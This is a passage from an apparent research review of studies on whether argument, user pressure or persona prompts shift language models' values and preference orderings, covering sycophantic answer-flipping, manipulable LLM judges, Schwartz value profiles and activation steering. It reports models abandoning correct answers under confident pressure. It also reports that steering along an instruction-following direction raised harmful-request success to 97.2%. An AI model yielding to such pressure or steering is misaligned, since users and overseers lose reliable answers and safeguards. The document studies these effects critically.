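Huang and Zhang also ranked models by how easily a user's opinion moved them and by how easily a challenge did. The two rankings were essentially uncorrelated (−0.01 on average). A fairly confident opinion raised GPT-5 mini's flip rate by 38 points, while a challenge expressing mild doubt raised it by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. An experimenter who used only one kind of pressure could easily misjudge how firm a model's preferences are.

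A user may also challenge an answer that the model rarely gives. In a further test, the researchers started from the verdict that a model had given less often in its 21 attempts. Hearing the opposite opinion then raised the flip rate by 33 to 77 points in nine of ten models. The model often changed its answer almost regardless of what the user said, mostly returning to its usual verdict.

Arithmetic questions have a right answer, so they show more clearly how much the behaviour behind a flip can differ. Under most kinds of polite pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 visibly recalculated in 70 to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% in the control, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without showing any calculation. Faced with a confident opinion, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones.

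Questions about values have no agreed correct answers, but an experimenter could still look for something like recalculation by varying the quality of an argument. A model that has taken the argument seriously should respond differently to a worse version, while a model that gives way to any confident user will accept a bad argument as readily as a good one.

Huang and Zhang found that, when asked for yes/no verdicts, several models became more likely to answer "no" under pressure, whatever the question was. The largest shift in this bias was 26 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the pressure was a very confident opinion. Such a bias could be mistaken for spread, the change in choices that nobody discussed. Suppose an experimenter pressed a model on one policy and then asked about five related ones, predicting "no" each time. All five answers could move in the predicted direction because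 the model had become more likely to say "no". Asking each question in two forms, so that "yes" supports the policy in one and opposes it in the other, would expose most of this bias.

### A connected belief and an unimportant one

Researchers sometimes test whether a changed answer is genuine by repeating the question. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) used an automated procedure to try to persuade models of misinformation, then separately repeated the original question to confirm that the answer had changed. This check can catch a reply that was merely polite, but it is informative only if the conversation stays in the model's context, since the weights don't change. It also covers only the answer that the persuasion targeted. Geng and colleagues examined whether models' behaviour matched their stated beliefs, which is a separate question from whether other preferences change.

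Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, measured a connected belief. They had one copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, play a human character while another copy tried to make the character's beliefs more extreme. Each of the 3,309 characters was based on one respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. One character, Yolanda Cruz, is a slightly conservative 34-year-old who works part time as a secretary or administrative assistant in a large north-eastern city.

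The experiment had these steps:

1. The influencer chats with the character until it has found a belief that matters to the character.
2. Outside the conversation, the character states another belief that follows naturally from the first but is distinct from it. This is the connected belief.
3. The character also picks the belief it cares about least from a list of ten, such as "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches".
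4. The two models talk for 30 turns. In the *resonance* condition, the influencer tries to strengthen the important belief. In the *persuasion* condition, it promotes the unimportant one. In the controls, it discusses the same belief neutrally.
5. Every five turns, the character answers a questionnaire about how important a belief is, how it feels about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would join a protest that might turn violent or go to war for the belief.

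The early search for beliefs and all the questionnaires are left out of the conversation history, so the character never sees its earlier ratings.

Both kinds of pressure made the characters more extreme than their controls, and strengthening an important belief had the larger effect. In the resonance condition, ratings of the important and connected beliefs rose together, while ratings of the unimportant belief stayed fairly low and stable. Seckin and colleagues conclude that the effect spread through a system of related beliefs, and they offer this as evidence that the character hadn't merely become agreeable or drifted towards higher ratings.

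The design has much of what a test of spread needs. It measures something nobody was arguing about, includes a belief that shouldn't change, and keeps the questions from influencing each other. The result is quite different from what Coppock and Green found in their human experiments, where persuasion on one topic had almost no effect on others. But there are several other possible explanations for this result.

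The connected belief has no reported control. Seckin and colleagues show its ratings only for conversations in which the influencer was pushing. To measure spread, they would also need its ratings after neutral conversations about the same important belief:

$$\text{spread} = (C_{\text{push}} - C_{\text{neutral}}) - (U_{\text{push}} - U_{\text{neutral}})$$

Here $C$ is the average rating of the connected belief and $U$ that of the unrelated one. They use a calculation of this form to compare resonance with persuasion, but not to compare the connected belief with the unimportant one. Suppose the connected belief's rating rises from 3 to 4 under pressure, but would have reached 3.8 after a neutral chat on the same subject. Then the pressure caused little of the rise. Ratings of the important belief stayed fairly flat in the neutral conversations, so ratings of the connected belief probably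 would have too, though this is an inference.

Some of the connected beliefs nearly repeat the important ones. Here are three of the published pairs, paraphrased:

| Important belief | Connected belief |
|---|---|
| A job you enjoy does a lot for your well-being | People need meaningful work to be happy and mentally healthy |
| On the internet, people make themselves look better than they are | On the internet, many people keep quiet about their real difficulties |
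| Life gets better after retirement | Quiet evenings make family life calmer |

In the first pair, a rise in the second rating is little evidence of spread, because both questions measure almost the same belief. The third pair is a better test, because someone could value quiet evenings without having any view on retirement. The reported averages combine close and distant pairs. Sorting the pairs by similarity and checking whether the effect remains among the distant ones would largely settle whether the change spreads.

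The unimportant belief is also a poor comparison, because it is both unrelated to the conversation and something the character cares little about. If the influencer had made the character more passionate about everything it already valued, the connected belief would rise and the unimportant one, a preference for mountains, would not. A better control would be an unrelated belief that starts out equally important, such as Yolanda's views on raising children when the conversation is about her job.

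The two beliefs may also have started at different levels, so the comparison should use each belief's change since the start of the conversation.

The character could also have copied numbers from the influencer into its questionnaire, if the influencer mentioned the commitments in its prompt. In the pressure conditions, that prompt gave the influencer extreme commitments: 80 hours a week and \$10,000 a month for the belief, with feelings of 100 out of 100 towards supporters and 0 towards opponents. In the controls, it gave zero hours, zero dollars and 50 for both groups. If the character had copied indiscriminately, its ratings of the unimportant belief should have risen too, and they stayed fairly low. But it might have copied the numbers only for beliefs that seemed to be on the same subject.

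Finally, the model is playing a character. A language model that continues a story about someone becoming a fanatic about healthy living will probably make that person keener on fresh air too. That would be consistent characterization, and it could happen without any change in how the model ranks outcomes when it isn't playing the character. By the end of the resonance conversations, the model declined to respond as a person and mentioned being an AI in 6 to 8% of answers. Removing these answers left the main pattern unchanged.

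Even if the spread is real, it would not yet be a coherent reorganization. The influencer strengthened a belief that the character already held, so no preference had to reverse. Ratings of separate beliefs also don't show whether choices between them still fit one ordering, since all the beliefs on a subject could become more important without changing their order. The persuasion condition comes closer to what the test requires because the character takes up something it didn't care about before, but Seckin and colleagues don't report a connected belief for that condition.

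Seckin and colleagues mention repeating the experiment on two other open models and give results for one, Qwen3-8B. The main effects were similar there, but the results don't include the connected belief, so the evidence for spread comes from one small model. The researchers leave for future work whether the characters would keep a coherent set of beliefs if someone challenged them afterwards.

### Rankings made from pressed answers

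Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, studied models that act as judges and compared their whole rankings before and after persuasion. Developers often have one model compare other models' answers, then combine many such comparisons into a ranking. Dutta and Moharir gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 100 prompts, each with two answers from other systems, and asked which answer was better. They then challenged the decision by expressing doubt, saying that experts disagreed, or arguing for one of the answers.

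The judges changed only two of 200 decisions when the researchers repeated the question, and none after a neutral request to reconsider. They flipped 49% of decisions when a challenge favoured the answer they had rejected, and 74% when the challenge cited experts.

The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the decisions before and after the challenge, which gave two rankings of the systems. Kendall's $\tau$ between the rankings was 0.50, and six of eight entries changed position. With eight entries there are 28 pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.50 means that seven pairs changed order. (Two of the entries were labels that lumped together answers of unknown origin. Among the six identified systems, the effect was smaller.)

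The apparently reorganized ranking comes entirely from answers that the researchers had challenged, each time pushing the judge away from its original choice. The fall in $\tau$ therefore summarizes how many challenged answers changed and which ones. It can't show whether pressure on one comparison affects another, because each comparison had its own conversation and the judge never saw the other challenges.

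A constant push could produce such a ranking without altering any utility. Suppose a judge ranks systems X, Y and Z in that order, at equal intervals, and each challenge is strong enough to overcome one interval but not two. Challenging all three comparisons separately reverses X against Y and Y against Z but leaves X above Z. The judge's answers now form a cycle, with X over Z, Z over Y, and Y over X, although its underlying ordering hasn't changed. A Bradley–Terry model will still fit a score to each system, which may hide the cycle. Before treating such a ranking as a new ordering, an experimenter should check how well it predicts the individual choices.

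Two details in the study fit this explanation. Most of the movement was among systems in the middle of the ranking, while the top system kept its place. Decisions also flipped more often on close calls, changing in 75% of cases where the two judges had initially disagreed, compared with 43% where they had agreed.

Dutta and Moharir also ran a fairer version, in which the answer the challenge favoured did not depend on the judge's choice. Only 19.4% of decisions flipped. The overall ranking of the six identified systems didn't change, though with so few systems the uncertainty was large (the 95% interval for $\tau$ ran from 0.60 to 1.00). In separate rankings for each kind of challenge, one pair of systems changed order after doubt, one after an appeal to experts, and two after an argument.

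In this version, the judges ended up choosing the favoured answer 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request. They must therefore have abandoned their first choice about as often when the challenge supported it as when it opposed it. Someone persuaded by the content of an argument wouldn't do that. More likely, these judges sometimes take any challenge as a sign that they should change their answer.

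To test whether changes spread, the researchers would have to challenge a judge on some comparisons, keep those challenges in its context, and fit the new ranking only to unchallenged comparisons. If arguing that one answer was too long made the judge prefer shorter answers elsewhere, its ranking would have changed for a reason the experimenter could have predicted.

Huang and Zhang's procedure could be adapted similarly. After the user's line, the experimenter would ask about a moral account other than the disputed one. The 21 earlier verdicts already provide a baseline for each account, and a run without the user's line would serve as the control. The line would need to give a reason, such as that a lie is wrong even when it spares someone's feelings. Verdicts on other kind lies should then move towards "wrong", while the verdict on an account of careless parking should not. A second version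 in which the user only states the verdict would show how much of the movement occurs without the reason.

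## Questionnaire studies of whole value profiles

An experimenter who studies single policies or moral accounts has to work out case by case which other answers an argument should change. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which many studies of language models use, makes a general prediction for broad values such as tradition or achievement, and psychologists have tested that prediction on people.

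### Schwartz's circle

The theory arranges ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values reflect similar motives, so a person can easily pursue both, while values on opposite sides conflict. The table below pairs each value with the one roughly opposite it, using definitions condensed from Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*. The order around the circle runs down the left-hand values, then down the right-hand ones, and returns from universalism to self-direction.

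| Value | Concerned with | Opposite value | Concerned with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Security | Safety and stability |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Conformity | Not violating norms or harming others |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs |
| Achievement | Personal success through competence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to you |
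| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and nature |

(The pairs are approximate, because Schwartz puts conformity and tradition in the same segment.)

When one value becomes more important to someone, its neighbours should too, and the values across the circle should become less important. A simple way to put numbers on this is to space the ten values evenly, 36 degrees apart, and let the expected change depend on the angle:

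$$\Delta_j = \Delta_i \cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in the value that moved, $\Delta_j$ is the expected change in another value, and $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are their positions on the circle. If achievement rises by one point, hedonism and power should rise by about 0.8, tradition and universalism should fall by about 0.8, and benevolence should fall by 1. The cosine is only a convenient choice, but the theory predicts which values should rise and which fall.

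The scoring method alone can produce the predicted fall in opposite values. Some people rate everything as important, so researchers often subtract a person's average rating from each of their scores. Suppose only achievement rises, by one point. After the subtraction, it has risen by 0.9 and each of the other nine values has fallen by 0.1, including its opposite, benevolence. Rankings and forced choices have the same effect, since one value can only move up if another moves down. A rise in the neighbouring values is therefore better evidence than a fall in the opposite ones.

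### Value change in people

*The structure of intraindividual value change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) tested the prediction in four studies that followed the same people over time. The studies differed in country, language, life circumstances and questionnaire. Compatible values tended to change in the same direction and conflicting values in opposite directions. Values changed more in people who had been through more life-changing events, and age made little difference once those events were taken into account.

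These value changes are much more connected than the changes Coppock and Green found in policy opinions. But someone who has just had a first child may care more about security and less about excitement because the child affects each directly. The studies show a pattern in how values change, but they can't show that a change in one value caused the changes in the others, which dynamic constraint would require.

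In *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues report that incoherent values tend to come before value change among children and adolescents in several cultures. Nobody seems to have tested this in language models. If it held for them, a model whose profile fitted the circle poorly might be easier to shift, so an experimenter should measure the fit before and after the argument.

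*The dual route to value change* (Bardi and Goodwin, 2011) defines value change in people broadly, as a change in a value's importance that shows in its rating or ranking on a questionnaire, including temporary responses to an experiment. It lists priming (bringing a value to mind with a cue) and direct persuasion among the routes to such change. By this definition, almost any conversation that alters a model's questionnaire answers has changed its values.

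### Stability across conversation topics

In an early study, *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tested how much models' value profiles depend on the preceding conversation. They had 21 models chat with a copy of themselves that was playing a human user. The topics were grammar, jokes, poetry, history and chess. After three messages, they gave the model a 40-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, putting each item to a separate copy of the conversation.

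The study used two measures from psychology. *Ipsative stability* is the correlation between the order of a single profile's ten values after a conversation on one topic and their order after a conversation on another. *Rank-order stability* compares individuals. If Gandalf cares more about tradition than another character does after a chat about chess, it measures whether he still does after a chat about poetry.

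Among models that weren't playing a character, ipsative stability varied widely, from 0.84 for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct to 0.47 for the chat version of LLaMa-2 70B and 0.17 for that model's base version, which was not trained as a chatbot. Human studies found 0.59 between the ages of 20 and 28. Kovač and colleagues point out that this comparison favors the models, because eight years of adult life are a bigger disturbance than a conversation about chess.

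Mixtral also played 60 characters from Tolkien's books. As the conversations grew from 3 messages to 43, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 to 0.15, while ipsative stability stayed about the same. Rank-order stability fell because the characters drifted towards a similar profile, even though each one's order of values remained fairly steady across topics. Measuring only ipsative stability would have missed this drift.

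Neither measure can detect a coherent reorganization. Suppose a model ranks universalism first, benevolence second, power fourth, achievement fifth and hedonism eighth, and an argument makes power and universalism trade places. If achievement and benevolence also trade places, the changes fit the circle. If achievement instead trades places with hedonism, it falls while its neighbour power rises, contrary to what the circle predicts. The rank correlation between the old and new profiles is 0.78 in both cases. So the 2024 results show how stable the profiles were, but the correlations alone cannot show whether the changes had a pattern.

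Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, came closer to testing for one. They found that larger models answered paraphrases and related questions on the same topic fairly consistently, at least as consistently as their human participants did. They then added the name of a value, such as "universalism", to the items of a shorter Schwartz questionnaire. If a model connects the word with the value, the word should have the most effect on answers to items about that value, but the names of other values tended to affect those answers more.

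This looks like instability, but the test was harsh because it treated every other value's name as unrelated to the item. On Schwartz's circle, naming a neighbouring value should also raise the answer, and naming an opposite value should lower it. Sorting the effects by distance around the circle and recording their direction would have tested the theory.

More recent models are still sensitive to wording. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 models sort 140 moral statements by priority. People placed the statements in nine columns, with room for only eight each in the top and bottom columns. The models ranked all 140, and a program divided each ranking into the same columns. This method, called a *Q-sort*, forces everyone to make trade-offs.

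Across ten repetitions of the task at the lowest randomness setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rankings correlated with each other at 0.997 and GPT-5.1's at only 0.48. Rewording the prompt had a larger effect. GPT-5.1's average profiles under two wordings correlated at 0.10 at the same setting and at 0.30 with more randomness. These two figures are rough because they rest on only three repetitions per wording.

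The models' structures also matched the human one poorly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no correspondence, the best score was 0.372, for GPT-5.1. A second measure, based on the distances between statements, gave at most 0.176. But the human structure comes from differences between 35 people, whereas each model's structure comes from differences between repeated runs of that one model. Two Qwen3 models gave the same ranking every time, so they had no variation to analyse and got no score. A simpler comparison, between each model's average ranking and the human viewpoints, avoids this problem but also gave weak results, with a median correlation of 0.143.

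Zheng and colleagues studied only static structure, since they did not intervene on the models between sorts. Running a Q-sort before and after giving a model an argument could show which statements moved together, but not whether the model's choices were coherent, because a single ranking of 140 statements cannot contain a cycle.

### Values that change together

Two studies from 2025 looked at how several values change, one by giving models different roles and the other by making moral dilemmas steadily more severe.

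Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, gave two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, a hundred invented roles, each with a name, gender, job and personality type. They also amplified features inside the models that they had found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into simpler components. Under each combination of role and amplification, the model answered questions about 17 values, including achievement, empathy, resilience and social cynicism. An algorithm then looked for values whose scores remained correlated after it had accounted for the other values, and drew a *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from each value to those it seems to affect.

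They checked the graph with 25 new roles and different questions. If the graph was right, when one value changed, the values downstream of it should have changed more often than the rest. For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw a graph of the same values based on Schwartz's theory and common sense. The table gives the average share of cases in which another value changed too.

| Model and method | Model's own graph: downstream | Model's own graph: others | GPT-4o's graph: downstream | GPT-4o's graph: others |
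|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The graphs fitted to the models' own answers were right more often than not, though sometimes by a small margin. GPT-4o's graph was misleading in every row, because the values it marked as downstream changed less often than the others.

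These changes follow a pattern, which carried over to new roles and questions. Kang and colleagues also conclude that the models' values are organized differently from human ones, but the evidence for that is weaker, because GPT-4o's graph is one model's interpretation of the theory and most of the 17 values aren't among Schwartz's ten. The check also counts a change in either direction as a success, so it can't test whether neighbouring values rise and opposing ones fall. A new role also changes many things at once. Being told that it is an energy manager called Molly Lopez may affect a model's answers on achievement and on empathy separately, just as having a first child may affect several of a parent's values separately.

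Wu and colleagues gave nine models 3,302 stories, each with five increasingly difficult dilemmas. In one story, you find a wallet full of cash when you badly need money. A stranger demands it, then someone claims the cash is for a child's medical treatment, then that person threatens you, and finally a police officer orders you to hand it over. At each step the model chose between two actions, and the prompt included the previous steps and the model's choices. Three models, including two of the nine, had labelled each action with the value it served. A value's score is the share of times the model chose it when it was on offer, minus one half.

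The values stayed in much the same order from the first step to the last, with universalism usually at the top and hedonism at the bottom, but their strengths changed. Universalism became stronger, from 0.268 to 0.339 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, while benevolence became weaker, from 0.232 to 0.136 in GLM-4-Air. These two values are neighbours on the circle, so they should have risen or fallen together.

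That could be evidence against the circle, but the dilemmas also changed at every step. A police officer's order raises different issues from a lost wallet, and a model with fixed priorities might respond to each differently. Each choice also favours one value over another, so when the neighbouring values universalism and benevolence compete, a gain for universalism is a loss for benevolence. Comparing choices at the fifth step with and without the first four in the prompt could separate the effect of the earlier steps from the effect of a harder dilemma. Wu and colleagues also presented dilemmas alone, and describe the resulting choices as short-term and centred on care.

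They also report cycles, and infer that the models have no stable moral principles, but their main example isn't a cycle. DeepSeek-V3 chose care over sanctity 59% of the time, sanctity over fairness 57%, and care over fairness 52%. The order care, sanctity, fairness predicts the more common choice in all three comparisons, although the 52% figure is lower than strong stochastic transitivity allows.

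Some of the results for Schwartz's values are real reversals. GLM-4-Air chose self-direction over conformity 65% of the time, conformity over stimulation 77%, and stimulation over self-direction 80%. The 80% figure probably rests on very few dilemmas, because the three models listed for that comparison chose self-direction in 20%, 40% and 40% of cases, which would match one or two choices out of five. If there were only five dilemmas, a model choosing at random would pick stimulation in at least four of them about 19% of the time.

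A cycle among value labels can also occur without a cycle among outcomes, because each comparison uses different stories. A model might choose stimulation over self-direction in stories where little is at stake, but conformity over stimulation in stories where someone could get hurt. One consistent ranking of the outcomes could produce both choices. The study therefore shows that priorities vary with the situation, which is some evidence of instability but weak evidence of incoherence.

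### Personas that argue with each other

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, studied whether values change over repeated discussions. They based about 1,200 personas on respondents to the World Values Survey and placed each on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from survival (which emphasizes security) to self-expression. Each persona had about six conversations, on subjects such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers. Before every reply, the model had to infer the other persona's values and consider whether to bring them closer to those of its own persona. After each conversation, a summary of any change went into the persona's memory.

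Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged which values each persona expressed. The strict standard required each persona to lean clearly towards its assigned side.

| Model | Expressed its assigned values in the first two conversations | Drifted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

The low drift rates are weak evidence that the values were stable, because most personas never expressed their assigned values and so could hardly drift from them. The measure of drift also compares the first two conversations with the whole history, which includes those two, so it understates later change. It wouldn't count a shift from a strong to a slight preference for the same side.

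The personas' final profiles also tended to cluster. Only 10.3% of personas had been assigned values that were both traditional and survival-oriented, but by the end the judge put 18.4% of GPT-4o's personas and 39.2% of Gemma's in that group. Most of that gap must have been present early on, since so few personas drifted. Mixtral's Tolkien characters also became more alike, but gradually. In both cases, a researcher who compared the final values with the assigned ones might think conversation had reorganized the values, when the model had partly failed to play the character.

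Personas told to be persuasive also had three to five times the odds of failing to express their assigned values. In a smaller test with 82 personas, removing the demographic details to leave only the values raised GPT-4o's success rate from 44% to 71%. Atif and colleagues do not report whether the few personas that drifted changed in a connected way, so the study provides evidence about stability and role-play failures, but not about reorganization.

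### A model that knows the theory

None of these studies found that an argument shifted a model's values in the pattern Schwartz's circle predicts. Such a result would be hard to interpret, because psychologists have published a great deal about the theory and its questionnaires. A model trained on that text could identify an item as measuring tradition and adjust its answers on both tradition and stimulation because the two conflict in the theory.

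The model wouldn't even need to recognize the theory, because ordinary writing about people also shows which values usually go together. If a user has spent ten minutes praising ambition, the most likely continuation may be the answers of an ambitious person, with higher ratings for power and lower ones for benevolence. Those answers would fit the circle because human values fit it. But the model's choices between outcomes in the same conversation might not change.

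Bardi and Goodwin's definition would count those ratings as a value change. That is reasonable for people, who seldom answer a questionnaire by working out what someone else would say, but language models do this whenever they play a character.

To measure how much of the pattern a model can produce from knowledge alone, an experimenter could ask a fresh copy that hasn't heard the argument to predict how someone who had come to care more about achievement would fill in the questionnaire. If its predictions matched the persuaded copy's answers, those answers wouldn't show whether the persuaded copy's values had changed or it had only predicted how such a person would respond.

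Choices where the model's own values depart from the circle would be more informative. Suppose a model's forced choices show, before any argument, that it values benevolence more whenever it values achievement more, although the two are opposites on the circle. A user then persuades it to care more about achievement. The model should now choose benevolent outcomes less often if it is reproducing the theory, but more often if the argument has changed its own priorities.

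The causal graphs provide a little evidence on this point. Kang and colleagues also asked Gemma and Llama to draw graphs of how the 17 values affect each other, and these predicted changes in the models' answers less well than graphs fitted to those answers. So the answers mostly changed in a different pattern from the one the models described. Both models are small, though, and a larger model's answers might follow the connections it describes more consistently.

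## Personas that reverse a whole ordering, and what is seen inside the model

A language model can answer a whole questionnaire or make forced choices in character. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found that a paragraph describing a character can change which of two tasks a model picks across thousands of tasks. They also examined the model's internal activity to see whether the model represents different characters' preferences in the same way.

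### Tasks, choices and a linear probe

Gilg and colleagues used two models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, and 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and requests for help with something harmful. Each prompt offered two tasks, and the model had to pick one and complete it. This makes the choices closer to revealed preferences than those in Mazeika and colleagues' work, where models chose between described outcomes. The utilities come from the same kind of fit as in that work.

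At each position in a text, every layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. Gemma's lists have 5,376 entries. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these numbers that predicts something the researchers have measured separately:

$$\hat{\mu} = w^\top x + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations at the end of a prompt containing a single task, $\hat{\mu}$ is the predicted utility of that task, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constant that predict best. On tasks left out of the fit, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left out a whole topic, such as coding, and tested the probe on that topic, the correlations were 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.

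A probe could do well just by recognizing kinds of task. If a model tends to pick mathematics, a probe can predict high utility whenever it detects mathematics. To check for this, Gilg and colleagues fitted a second probe to the output of a text encoder, a program that turns a text into numbers summarizing its content. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the one fitted to the models' own activations, especially on new topics.

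### The evil persona

Without instructions, both models answer as a helpful assistant. Gilg and colleagues wrote prompts for six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker who hates effort, and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. They then measured Gemma's utilities under each persona. The orderings suit the personas. The mathematician's three least favourite tasks all involve fiction, and one of the slacker's favourites is a simple question about whether sharks are mammals.

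Kross's utilities correlate with the assistant's at −0.146. An exact reversal would give −1 and two unrelated orderings would give 0, so the evil ordering is closer to a new one than to the old one upside down. If both sets of utilities roughly follow a bell curve, the share of pairs that the two orderings rank in opposite ways is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

where $r$ is the correlation. That comes to 55%, or nearly ten million of the 18 million possible pairs, from one paragraph of text.

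The probe fitted to the assistant's preferences still predicts some of Kross's. On activations produced under the Kross prompt, its predictions correlate with his utilities at +0.243, whereas a probe that only repeated the assistant's preferences would have scored about −0.146. But 0.243 is a weak correlation, and an earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found −0.16 for the same character. The results across all seven personas are more convincing. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each persona and tested it on each of the others, and in all 42 combinations the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' utilities would predict.

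They also paired each of 500 harmful requests with a benign one on the same topic to compare the two directly. They wrote replies that complied with both requests, then scored each exchange at the end of the reply.

| Average score, harmful minus benign | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the score from Gemma's activations was higher for the harmful exchanges, although the requests and replies were the same as before. The difference in the text encoder's scores kept its sign but moved 2.2 points in the same direction, about two fifths as far as Gemma's, so the wording of the conversation may explain part of the change.

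In another case, when the prompt told the model to lie, the encoder's scores for true and false statements reversed too. A text encoder doesn't choose between tasks, so a reversed probe score can't by itself show that a model has revalued its options. However, Gilg and colleagues fitted the encoder's probe to the same utilities, and they grant that it may have picked up something evaluative from them. The clean reversal for harm appeared only in Gemma at the end of the reply. The gap shrank without changing sign at the end of the user's request in Gemma and at both points in Qwen.

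### A line about cheese

Much shorter prompts also shift the model's preferences. Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese", or the opposite, and measured how much each task's chance of selection and probe score changed. On tasks about the subject in the prompt, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. They then tested conflicts between a task's subject and its type, for example by offering a maths problem about cheese after a prompt that praised cheese and called maths tedious. The two changes still correlated at 0.88.

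Another version changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or disliked a particular interest. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task about that interest, one of 50 tasks, showed the largest difference in probe score.

Reweighting predicts this pattern, but the prompt gave the model no reason to like cheese. In the earlier report, utilities refitted under simple prompts of this kind had a correlation of only 0.11 with the default utilities.

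The probe may measure how well a task fits the prompt rather than how strongly the model favours it. Gilg and colleagues tested this by *steering*, or changing the activations while the model runs. They added the probe's scaled weights to Gemma's activations on the words of one task and subtracted them on the words of the other. At the strongest setting they reported, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99% of the time. When they swapped the signs, it chose that same task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Under the Kross prompt, steering could also make Gemma choose a benign task over a harmful one, which is hard to explain as obedience to the prompt.

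Steering barely worked on Qwen, however, and erasing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98 to 99% of its choices unchanged. So the direction can control Gemma's choices, but Gemma can make almost all the same choices without it.

### Is there an ordering underneath?

If one underlying agent were playing every persona, some of its own preferences might show up in all of them. Gilg and colleagues looked for such preferences in the errors of their probes. They applied a probe trained on one persona to another, removed whatever the two personas' own utilities could explain, and checked whose preferences the remainder resembled. It most resembled the mathematician's preferences, followed by the assistant's, which were about level with those of two other personas. They conclude that there is no clear preference attractor independent of persona.

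Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, the ordering that an experimenter measures before an argument also belongs to a persona. A change from that ordering is then a change from the default persona's preferences, which may not be what the model "really" prefers.

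### Values with and without a prompt

Someone arguing with a chatbot doesn't usually tell it to play a part. It would therefore help to know whether a value works differently inside the model when a prompt has asked for it. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared the two cases for Schwartz's ten values. They gave open models thousands of real user questions, once without instructions and once with a prompt to prioritize a value such as tradition. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into those that expressed the value and those that didn't. The difference between the average activations of the two groups is a *value vector*:

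$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{expressed}} - \bar{a}_{\text{not expressed}}$$

Each value thus has an intrinsic vector, from the answers without instructions, and a prompted one.

The two vectors for a value partly overlap, and steering with either makes the model express the value more. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, intrinsic vectors raised answers to a Schwartz questionnaire by an average of 1.74 points on its six-point scale, and prompted vectors by 2.21. Han and colleagues then removed from each vector the part it shared with the other. The intrinsic effect fell to 0.47 and the prompted effect to 1.62, so the part unique to the prompted vector changes answers much more than the part unique to the intrinsic one. The shared parts also roughly form Schwartz's circle, while the differences between the vectors do not.

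The remaining part of the intrinsic vectors is associated with more varied language. For achievement, steering with the intrinsic vector often produced words like "work" and "project", while the prompted vector tended to produce "achievement" and "goals". The part that prompting adds is similar across values and appears to be a general tendency to follow instructions. When Han and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along the average of these additions, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 97.2% of the time on one set of requests, up from 13.3%.

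The circle belongs to the shared part, so finding it in a model's activations after an argument wouldn't show whether the model had adopted a value or was following an instruction. The compliance direction might be more useful, because if an argument about welfare moved a model mostly along that direction, obedience would be a better explanation than persuasion. Nobody seems to have measured this during an argument, and a direction that responds to written instructions may not respond to a user's insistence. Also, "intrinsic" here means only that no prompt asked for the value.

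### The role-play objection

If a model's preferences reorganize coherently after an argument, a sceptic can reply that a short prompt can have the same effect, and that few people would say a model's values had genuinely changed because someone told it to adopt the persona of Damien Kross.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) proposed describing chatbots as playing roles, so that people could use familiar words such as "knows" and "thinks" without ascribing to the models human characteristics they lack. On this view, an argument may cue a new character who has come to share the user's opinion. The model then continues the conversation as that character, and the preferences it expresses will be consistent if the character is.

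Let $G$ be a genuine shift, $R$ role-play, and $E$ the observation that the model's preferences have reorganized. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid R)}$$

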